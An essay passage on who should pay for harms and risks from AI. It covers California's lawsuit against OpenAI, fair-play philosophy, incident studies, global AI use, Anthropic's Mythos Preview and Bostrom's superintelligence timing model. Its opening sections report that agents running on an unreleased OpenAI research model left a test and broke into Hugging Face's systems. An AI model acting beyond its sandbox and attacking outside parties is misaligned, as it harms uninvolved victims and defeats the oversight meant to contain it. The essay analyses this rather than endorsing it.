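On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this endangers the public and is therefore a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones. OpenAI had called the break-in unprecedented, while *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be true, since people may have good reason to expect a kind of accident that has never happened before.

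An order to give up profits takes away what a firm gained from a risky activity, whereas the benefit-burden principle makes the firm pay for the burden, and the two sums can be very different. A court might find very little profit to take from OpenAI, even if the damage was considerable, because the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company as a whole is losing money. Such an order also would not repay Hugging Face unless the court or the state passed on some of the money.

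OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. If every lab runs the same risk, punishing only one may be unfair, but that doesn't justify leaving the victims without compensation. It might be a reason for the labs to finance a common fund.

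OpenAI could also appeal to the usefulness of AI, because courts usually weigh usefulness in public nuisance cases, as Judge Alsup noted in the oil case. But Bonta is not asking the court to ban AI, so the court should weigh the harm against the usefulness of testing dangerous models *without adequate safeguards*, which is much harder to defend.

### AI, safety testing and the break-in itself

Hugging Face may have benefited from AI in general, from safety testing and from the break-in itself. These benefits affect a claim for compensation in different ways.

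The gain from AI in general is by far the largest, and Hugging Face chose it by going into the business. But that gain, like the gain from the railways in Losee, did not depend on leaving the victim unpaid. Much of it also comes from other developers, including the makers of the model Hugging Face used to investigate the attack. A haulage firm whose flour lorry breaks a baker's window still owes him for the glass, even though he earns his living from flour.

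OpenAI can argue more convincingly that Hugging Face benefits from safety testing. Hugging Face's platform is full of other companies' models and data, which makes it an obvious target for a dangerous AI agent, so it has more reason than most to want developers to test their models before release. If testing cut its yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 2%, that would be worth $300,000 a year to it. But a test that stayed inside the sandbox would have shown OpenAI how capable its models were without harming Hugging Face. Hugging Face's interest in testing is a reason to let OpenAI run tests, and perhaps to accept some risk from them, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI from paying for the accidents they cause.

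Hugging Face also benefited from the break-in itself, because it found and closed holes in its systems and improved its alerts. Of the three benefits, the case for reducing damages is strongest for this one. It would not have happened without the harm, and it concerns the same interest, the security of the company's servers, so the Restatement's rule on special benefits could apply. Suppose the clean-up cost $2 million and a security firm would have charged $200,000 to find the same holes. A court might then reduce the damages to $1.8 million. Hugging Face could still object that it never ordered the inspection and might have preferred to spend the money on something else.

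OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world. If it was, the warning may have been worth far more than $2 million, but nearly all of that value went to other companies and the public, so OpenAI cannot deduct it from what it owes Hugging Face. Those who learned from the warning do have some reason to help pay for it.

### Fair play and the neighbourhood loudspeakers

A defender of the objection could argue instead that anyone who takes the benefits of AI ought to accept a share of its burdens, including accidents like this one. This argument relies on the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart stated in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) and John Rawls developed in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). Under this principle, when people restrict their own freedom under common rules to produce something that benefits them all, those who take the benefit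 owe it to the others to do their part. If four flatmates take turns cleaning the kitchen, one who eats there every day but skips his week wrongs the other three, even if he never promised to clean.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that your neighbours find a public address system and set up a programme of neighbourhood entertainment, assigning each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. Nozick thought you would still not have to give up your day when it came, partly because a year of broadcasts might be worth less to you than that day. More generally, he denied that people can give others benefits they didn't ask for and then demand payment.

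A. John Simmons agreed with much of this but thought it missed the distinction between benefits people accept and benefits they merely receive, which he drew in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, a man called Jones refuses to contribute to a well his neighbours plan to dig, then takes water from it at night. Jones has accepted the benefit, so he owes a share of the cost. The listener in Nozick's example mostly just received a benefit, since the sound reached the house anyway. For Simmons, someone accepts a benefit by trying to get it or by taking it willingly and knowingly. He thought a person takes an unavoidable benefit willingly only if they think it worth what they must give in return.

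A paying ChatGPT user accepts a benefit, as Jones does at the well, but unlike Jones pays the price asked for it. The user therefore seems to owe OpenAI no further share of the burden. A free user also accepts the benefit and can easily leave. But OpenAI chose to charge nothing, presumably because free users help its business, so it cannot bill them later, just as a shop cannot later bill people for free samples. Both kinds of user might still owe something to outsiders whom the activity harms. That would support a levy on users, or higher prices that cover the developer's liability.

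Someone who is exposed to AI's risks but doesn't use it has done much less. If their bank cuts its fees because it uses AI, they receive a benefit, perhaps without knowing it, and could avoid it only by searching for a bank that uses no AI. By Simmons's test they owe nothing for that benefit, so they have no duty to put up with a theft by somebody's AI agent.

Hugging Face does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It has accepted the benefits of AI as fully as any company could, but it was an exposed non-user of the research model that attacked it. Nobody outside OpenAI could use that model, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Working in the AI industry might commit a company to accepting the industry's ordinary burdens, such as competition and stricter regulation, but it is hard to argue that these include unannounced attacks by another company's test models.

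Even if Hugging Face had accepted all of this, fair play would require it to bear only its share of the cost. Suppose ten companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, gain equally from AI, and OpenAI's agents do $1 million of damage to Hugging Face. If the ten split the cost equally, each bears $100,000, so Hugging Face collects $900,000 from the others. If it collects nothing, it bears ten times its share, and the other nine, including OpenAI, bear none.

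### Public goods that people never chose

The best reply to Nozick is that his entertainment example is a poor test. People can do without loudspeakers, but they cannot live decently without protection from invasion, epidemics and crime, and such protection usually cannot be given to one house in a street and not the next. George Klosko defended this view in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), arguing that people can owe a share of the cost of such goods without having accepted them, provided that the goods are indispensable and worth what they cost them, and that the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. For example, a householder who never asked for a flood wall still owes her part of its cost if the town would flood without it.

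This strong argument weakens any defence of the injured that relies only on their not having chosen AI. It gives little support to most AI products, since people can live well without a chatbot. It better supports safety testing, because if untested models might attack hospitals and banks, everyone needs somebody to test them, whether or not they asked for it. OpenAI says other developers' models, including freely available ones, will soon be as capable as its own. If so, what it learns from its tests could also help protect people from those models.

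However, OpenAI is also one of the sources of the danger. It is fair for a town to charge householders for a wall against a river, but not for the owner of a dam upstream to charge them for a wall against his dam.

Klosko's condition about fair burdens also rules out leaving the whole loss with one victim. Most people accept that a country needs an army and that all citizens owe taxes for it, even those who never wanted one. But if a stray shell from an exercise destroys a farmer's barn, the army should pay for the barn out of taxes, including the farmer's own, rather than leave the farmer with the loss. If safety testing is a public good of the same kind, Hugging Face might owe a small contribution towards it, perhaps through taxes, but should still get the cost of its clean-up back. If the public benefits as much as the argument claims, taxpayers might reasonably share that cost with OpenAI.

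### How often the victim is not the user

The fair-play argument is weakest against people who did not use the system that harmed them, so it matters how common they are. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines reports of 499 incidents from two public databases. It records who was harmed in each incident or, if the report was unclear, who would have been harmed in the worst case. In most incidents, those people or groups had not deliberately interacted with the system, as when someone is the subject of a faked video. Malicious use, the most common cause, played a part in 198 of the incidents.

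Li and colleagues conclude that the people who choose generative AI's benefits run relatively little risk, while those who did not choose them suffer most of the harm and miss the benefits. Their data don't show that this second group misses the benefits, because the study recorded who had used the system involved in each incident, not who used AI at other times. A woman whose face appears in a faked video may use a chatbot every day. She would then benefit from AI, even though she accepted nothing from the person who made the video or the company whose software he used.

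Other counts are less one-sided. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of 639 incidents that found the opposite, with the great majority harming the person using the system. That study covered all kinds of AI and used language models to sort the reports, and most of the harms it counted were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how generative AI and older kinds of AI cause harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked at 962 incidents involving AI of every kind. It counted members of the public among the victims in 39% and users in 35%, and one incident could count towards both. Its "public" means people harmed in ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, and leaves out employees, organisations and celebrities, so the 39% does not cover every non-user.

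Children are often exposed to the risks of AI without having agreed to them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents involving minors. In one, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images, which spread through group chats. The girls in the pictures had never used the app. In another, a weapon-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The school had chosen the system, and the student could hardly have opted out.

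All these studies count press reports and similar public records, so they cannot show how likely a non-user is to suffer harm. Journalists write more about a faked video of a politician than about someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, and harms like dependence fall mostly on users. Non-users could therefore make up a much smaller share of victims than the 499 incidents suggest. But that share would have to be tiny before a developer could safely assume that the person claiming against it had accepted the benefits of its product.

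Many of these victims also have nobody to claim from. When someone uses AI to commit fraud, the fraudster should pay first, but victims often cannot find the fraudster or learn which company's model was involved. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 3,828 involved malicious use, and 1,706 of those have no recorded provider or deployer. Hugging Face at least knew within days whom to ask. Victims who never find out whose model was involved cannot use a right to sue the developer, so only insurance or a compensation fund could pay them.

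## People in countries that use little AI

Hugging Face earns its money from AI, but AI could also harm people who have never used it and live thousands of miles from the companies that build it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. The paper's first version dates from 2016, several years before ChatGPT. The risk in this example comes from superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses human thinking in general.

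### The girl's share of the risk

The argument starts from the girl's exposure and ends with what others should do about it:

1. Creating superintelligence would carry some risk of destroying humanity.
2. The girl bears that risk along with everyone else, although she has no part in the project and never agreed to it.
3. Fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate portion of the benefits if things go well.
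4. So anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to prefer ways of developing AI that give reasonable compensation, or a share of the benefits, to everyone they put at risk. That includes at least every human alive during the dangerous period.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Bostrom and colleagues do not defend with a theory of fairness. They were looking for policy changes that people with different values would have reason to want if superintelligence were coming. Their conclusion therefore applies only to people who give fairness some weight, but most people do.

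According to the public-benefit objection, the benefits of AI cancel a claim that people at risk would otherwise have. Here, the girl's claim is to a share of those benefits. The two arguments lead to the same conclusion if she receives a share that matches her risk, since she then has nothing left to claim. They lead to different conclusions if AI makes the world much richer but little of the wealth reaches her village.

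A matching share is hard to calculate. Economists often price a small risk of death by how much extra pay people want for taking it, and richer people want more. Suppose superintelligence exposes everyone to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and an American would want $1,000 to accept it and a villager in Azerbaijan $100. Paying each of them that amount would give the American ten times as much for the same danger. Equal payments seem fairer, and $100 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people comes to $820 billion, more than a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together. If the chance were 1 in a million, $1 each would be enough, for a total of $8.2 billion. Nobody can measure the chance well enough to choose between these sums. The girl's family would also have to rely on other people's estimates, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for a non-expert, the possibility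 that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.

### Paying for exposure

Bostrom and colleagues derive the Risk Compensation Principle from this example. Under this principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activity puts at risk. They think paying for the risk itself matters most when full payment after the harm is impossible or unlikely, for instance because the victim is dead or whoever caused the harm has too little money or insurance.

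If a restaurant's wood-fired oven burns a neighbouring bookseller's awning, she will still be there to collect damages and the restaurant can afford to pay them, so there is little need to make it pay for the risk in advance. Suppose instead that her neighbour is a fireworks factory, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill her and bankrupt its owner. A right to damages after the explosion is worth nothing to her and very little to her family, but she can spend a yearly payment while she is alive, perhaps on moving away. Superintelligence poses a similar risk, except that nobody can escape it by moving away.

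Taken literally, the principle would require everyone to pay everyone else, since every driver and cook puts other people at some small risk. Fletcher's idea of reciprocity sensibly limits the principle by holding that people who impose similar risks on one another owe each other nothing for them. Bostrom and colleagues also warn against discouraging useful risk-taking. Neither limit removes the girl's claim, because she poses no comparable danger to AI developers.

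The principle leaves open whether developers, users or taxpayers should pay, but it is hard to reconcile with giving the people at risk nothing.

### How many people use AI

The objection's second premise is that nearly everyone gains from AI. People gain most directly by using it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product. It divides countries into the "Global North", which is roughly the rich countries, and the "Global South", which is the rest.

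| Place | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Azerbaijan | 14.2% | 17.7% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% |

Azerbaijan is no longer a good example of a country that uses little AI, since its rate of AI use is almost exactly the world average. In June 2026 its government signed an agreement with OpenAI on AI-based learning tools for more than 500,000 students, according to Azernews' *ChatGPT holds nearly 80% share of Azerbaijan’s AI chatbot market* (2026). The girl may soon use AI at school. Cambodia, which has the lowest rate on Microsoft's list, would now be a better example.

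According to Microsoft figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so on these figures more than 4 billion of them did not use generative AI.

Microsoft stresses that the gap in AI use between North and South is widening. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but mainly because the North started from a higher level, as use grew by about a quarter in both. If the South keeps adding about 3 points a year, half of its working-age people will use AI in roughly eleven years. Growth could well speed up, but if superintelligence arrives sooner, many people will face the risk from AI before they have ever used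 it.

These are rough estimates. Microsoft adjusts data from its own software to account for countries where people use other devices or have no internet. It gives twelve West African countries, from Nigeria to Mauritania, the same rate of 10.1%, so it presumably did not measure each one separately. It estimated a rate of 28.3% for the United States in the second half of 2025, but the researchers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on found that 56% of adults there were using generative AI late that year. If Microsoft's method misses half the users everywhere, the true figure for Azerbaijan in early 2026 was about 35%, still a minority.

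Many people in poorer countries can't use AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues, who developed Microsoft's method, found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP (*Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). In the Global South, only about 66% of people use the internet, compared with 90% in the Global North, and 11% have no electricity. If an American turns down AI because she dislikes chatbots, a developer could argue that she has only herself to blame for missing the benefit, but that argument doesn't apply to someone with no electricity.

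### Gains and losses for people who do not use AI

A defender of the objection can answer that AI benefits people who never use it. For example, a company could use AI to find a drug that cures a child in a village without internet. But the price may keep the drug from that child, because a patent, which usually lasts 20 years, lets its owner charge more than many poor families can afford. The child is more likely to benefit if a charity or government pays, or after the patent expires.

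Free models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are a more immediate benefit. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes how models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread in Africa among people who had little access to AI before. Once someone has a copy, no company can raise its price or take it away. But criminals can download the models too, and few villagers have computers that can run the best ones.

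The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* finds that countries also differ sharply in how well they can turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services. It concludes that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific models adapted to local languages and needs.

That conclusion weakens the objection. A small model that diagnoses crop disease in Khmer could help a Cambodian farmer a lot, but the risk of superintelligence comes from attempts to build the most powerful models. If he could have the small model without those attempts, its benefits do not compensate him for the risk, just as Losee could have had his railways even if the boiler's owners had paid him. Small models do draw on research that went into large ones, but the farmer does not need the next frontier model to get help with his crops.

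AI also causes losses in countries that use little of it. Suppose a London airline replaces its call centre in Manila with AI and saves $10 million a year. It passes $6 million on to passengers in lower fares and keeps $4 million. The workers find other jobs but together earn $5 million a year less, so the world gains $5 million a year overall. Like the young programmer, the workers have lost out to a cheaper competitor, which does not normally entitle anyone to damages. If the call centre had been in Leeds, the British government could have taxed the airline's gain to help the workers, but the Philippine government can tax very little of it.

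### Claude Mythos Preview

A powerful model may have few users at first even when its danger is worldwide. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

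Anthropic gave the model to 11 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic wanted better safeguards against dangerous uses before it offered models of this kind to everyone.

But the risk extended far beyond the partners, because phones, banks and hospitals worldwide run on the same software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

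Some institutions abroad got access quickly. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to bring Mythos to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But in May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that banks, software companies and governments in the European Union could not test their defences against it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, said that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks.

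In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) names Samsung and NATO as reported additions. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The American government then barred the company from supplying certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public and stopped the wider rollout of its sister model, Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Some companies in the project could still use Mythos Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. In October Anthropic widened access again by inviting security professionals to apply for its most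 capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

Limiting access to the model was not in itself unfair to the people who didn't get it. If Anthropic had released it to everybody in April, criminals would have had it too, and people in Azerbaijan would have been in greater danger. Azerbaijanis also gained from the partners' work. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a partner repairs a browser, users in Azerbaijan get the repair free, just as Americans do. This is some of the best evidence for the objection, because it shows AI protecting people who have never used it against the same kind of harm it exposes them to.

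But the protection was uneven. A bank in Baku that wrote its own software gained nothing from fixes to Apple's software, and without the model it could not search its own code as thoroughly. Someone with an old phone that no longer receives updates may be worse off, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. Such phones are probably more common in poor countries.

People in countries that use little AI might reasonably prefer protection to money. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, but only to organisations it had admitted. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect. Almost everyone depends on such software, so this gift is closer to compensation for exposure to risk, but it comes to about a twentieth of a cent per person worldwide.

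### Hansson's condition

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a *prima facie* moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that can be outweighed. It is outweighed if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Road traffic may be an example. Other people's cars endanger a villager, but she can travel by bus, buy food that lorries deliver and call an ambulance. If the rules of the road protect her as well as they protect everyone else, she has good reason to accept the arrangement, even though the drivers didn't ask her permission.

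Hansson's condition is more favorable to the public-benefit objection than the benefit-burden principle is, because it counts benefits from the whole system, including those from other people's activities. Commissioner Earl made a similar appeal when he said that Losee shared in the general good. But Hansson's condition requires more than a share in the general good. The system must be equitable and must work to the advantage of each person it puts at risk, not just the public on average.

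Arguably, the girl in Azerbaijan already lives in such a system. She benefits from vaccines, weather satellites and mobile phones that foreigners developed without consulting her. Risks also cross borders in both directions. Azerbaijan exports oil, and the emissions from it endanger Americans who have no vote there. But the girl sells no oil herself, and it is hard to argue that already existing vaccines compensate her for a risk of human extinction.

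The case against is that neither she nor her government has much influence over that risk. A girl her age in Ohio can't vote either, but her parents can, and American politicians need their votes. Azerbaijan could ban ChatGPT, but its people would then lose the benefits and keep the risk, because a superintelligence built in California would be just as dangerous to them. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, so most governments can regulate little of the industry under their own laws. Even the EU, with a large market and its own AI law, had to wait for Mythos Preview.

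Tax gives other governments a little more leverage. In November 2026 Microsoft's Irish subsidiary registered for value-added tax in Azerbaijan, according to APA's *Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited registered for tax purposes in Azerbaijan* (2026). At the country's standard rate of 18%, a subscription that costs $20 a month before tax would bring the state $3.60. But sellers usually add this tax to the price, so most of the money would come from Azerbaijani customers. The girl's compensation would come from her neighbours, while tax on the developer's profits would go mostly to other countries.

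Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to protect the public, but its announcement also said that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Such a lead might make the world safer, which could benefit people outside the alliance. But they have no assurance that the leading countries will consider their interests, and Hansson's condition requires an advantage for them too.

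Anthropic has also expressed doubts about how well the industry controls the risk. In its technical report on Mythos Preview, quoted in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the company called it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. If that is right, promising the girl future benefits is not enough to meet the condition, because she also has to survive to enjoy them.

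Governments could bring her closer to a fair system by agreeing on safety limits, enforcing them against their own developers, and giving countries without developers a real say. She would also need a claim to some of the gains that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. It could come from an international fund or a contract such as the proposed Windfall Clause, in which developers promise in advance to share exceptional profits. American taxpayers and users in rich countries could pay along with developers, since they would share in the benefits and many of them, unlike her, can vote on the risk.

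## Superintelligence as risky surgery: benefits promised to everyone at risk

Superintelligence might kill the girl in Azerbaijan, but if nobody ever builds it, she will still die of something else, as will everyone now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by Bostrom, starts from this point and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but he can expect only a few more months without surgery, and a successful operation would give him many years of better health. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

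Longer life supports the public-benefit objection much better than a free chatbot does. Everyone whom superintelligence puts at risk would otherwise die eventually, and both the gain and the loss are years of life.

### How a 97% risk of death can raise life expectancy

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate they would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

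(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 left instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If better health also made each year after success worth two years now, the 60 years would count as 120, and the limit would rise to about 67%.

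These calculations treat the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the next one. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so in later versions he makes each extra year worth less than the one before. In his main example, the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, which lowers the limits in the two simple cases from 97% to 93% and from 33% to 26%. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but would still accept a risk of death just under 40% to double their remaining years, a gamble that plenty of people would also refuse.

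Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk. When a critic read the paper that way, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out a great deal. The paper is about when to launch superintelligence, not who should pay for the risk. It counts only people alive now, and Bostrom writes that it does not on its own support any particular policy. But a defender of AI developers can use the comparison with surgery to argue that if launching superintelligence leaves everyone at risk better off on average, developers may owe them nothing for the exposure.

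### Never, now or later

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. Most of the paper concerns a third choice, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. Waiting has a cost because people go on dying in the meantime. Suppose that the risk at launch is *p* today and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances, that people now die at a rate *m*, and that they would die at a much lower rate *n* after success. Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

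t = (1/r) × ln( p(m + r) / (m − n) )

years, or immediately if the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less.

With a risk of 50% today that shrinks by 5% a year, *r* is about 0.051, *m* is 1/40 and *n* is 1/1,400. The best wait is then nearly nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32% and about a fifth of the people alive today have died. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks at the same rate, it is best not to wait. When Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

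The case for compensation depends heavily on what the launch is compared with. In the 50% example, the average person can expect 40 more years of life if the developer never launches, 700 if it launches at once, and 774 if it waits nearly nine years. A developer that launched at once could truthfully claim to have added 660 years compared with never launching, but it would also have taken away 74 compared with waiting, by imposing a risk it could have reduced. Only benefits that depend on running that extra risk can count in exchange for it, just as Losee would have had the railways whether or not anyone paid for his buildings. Here, running the extra risk lowered life expectancy.

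The developer might reply that it could not have waited, because a rival would have launched first. Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control over the timing and that a badly run pause could make things worse, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers. If a rival would have launched the following month at the same risk, one developer's haste did people very little harm. That may excuse the individual developer, but the industry as a whole has still imposed the avoidable risk.

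Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, though he calculates that a steep fall in death rates would make longer pauses worthwhile. Suppose that ordinary research, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems, would add 20 years. If superintelligence would bring 1,400 years, the limit barely changes, from 97% to 96%. But if it would bring only the same 20 years, the limit falls from 33% to zero, because people would be taking the risk for years they would gain anyway.

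### A gain for each person

The objection succeeds only if each person at risk can expect a net benefit, so an average gain is not enough. In the simple model, the highest risk of death at which a person's life expectancy still rises varies greatly from person to person. The table lists these limits.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Limit if success adds 20 years |
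|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| Young child | 75 | 95% | 21% |
| Person of 80 | 10 | 99% | 67% |
| Person who never gets the treatments | 40 | 0% | 0% |

Bostrom discusses differences like those in the first three rows. He writes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. At a 30% risk, an 80-year-old gains from a launch even if it adds only 20 years, while the child loses, so the child could fairly ask for something more in return.

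For the person in the last row, any added risk is a loss. If she has 40 years left and superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing her, her expected remaining life falls to 36 years. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves who gets what outside the paper's scope. His calculation therefore assumes that everyone who survives receives the treatments, which someone in a village in Azerbaijan has reason to doubt.

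Average life expectancy can rise even if a very large number of people are in her position. Suppose that a tenth of humanity gets the treatments and lives another 1,400 years, while everyone else keeps the usual 40. If the launch succeeds, the average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. Even with a 50% chance that the launch kills everyone, the average would more than double, from 40 to 88 years. But life expectancy would fall from 40 to 20 years for nine people in ten.

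A defender of the developers can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows who will get the treatments. If the girl has even a 1% chance of getting them, success gives her an expected 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and her limit rises from zero to 25%. Even a small chance of such a large benefit would then justify a serious risk. This calculation values all 1,400 years equally, and with the 0.74 curve the limit is about 11%. It also treats her chance as fixed by a fair draw, when it would depend on prices, patents and export rules. The technology's owners and their governments would set these, and nothing yet obliges them to include her.

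Superintelligence could also help her without treating her. Bostrom expects that it could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, and it is hard to withhold that kind of protection from one village. If it lengthened an untreated person's life from 40 years to 45, her limit would be 1 − 40/45, or 11%. One critic feared instead that the people who controlled a superintelligence would use it to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value for everyone.

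Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk of doom could more generally mean the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case, under the simple model, it is also better to kill 97 people in every 100 for certain so that the other three can live for 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random part of humanity differently from allowing technology to progress. He added that a lottery with equal chances still leaves extremely unequal results, which many egalitarians care about.

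Both replies are reasonable, and the second weakens the objection. Before the lottery, each person gains two years on average, but afterwards 97 people have lost about 40 years each and get no benefit from the centuries the three survivors gain. The lottery is another Kaldor–Hicks improvement, but here the winners cannot compensate the losers later because the losers are dead.

### A patient whom nobody asked

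A heart patient also decides for himself whether to have the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, and calls the omission a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks anyone about to launch superintelligence needs informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone's consent, since that would amount to a ban.

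Consenting to something is different from having reason to consent to it. If your neighbour sold your house for twice its value while you were abroad, you would have had good reason to agree to the sale, but the neighbour would still have had no right to sell without your agreement. Likewise, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, even to save the patient's life. Bostrom's arithmetic can at most show that people have reason to accept the risk.

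In an emergency, surgeons operate on unconscious patients without consent, on the assumption that the patients would agree. Having reason to consent partly substitutes for actual consent in that case, but only because nobody can ask the patient. Most people could be asked about superintelligence through a survey or a vote, although that would be slow and expensive.

Häggström suspects that people would refuse. He guesses that the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would react with disbelief at the question rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. Bostrom explains in a footnote that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, care about other people, or misunderstand what is good for them. If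 such misunderstanding is common, a refusal could be a mistake, but we let patients refuse surgery even when they are mistaken.

They might also refuse for reasons unrelated to how long they themselves would live. A patient's grandchildren survive a failed operation, but a failed superintelligence could kill them too. Bostrom considers concern for family and finds that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would accept delay for the sake of the young and the young would accept haste for the sake of their grandparents. But these relatives are all already alive, and people also care whether anyone will live after them. One critic added this concern to the model by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 50% risk, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about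 16%.

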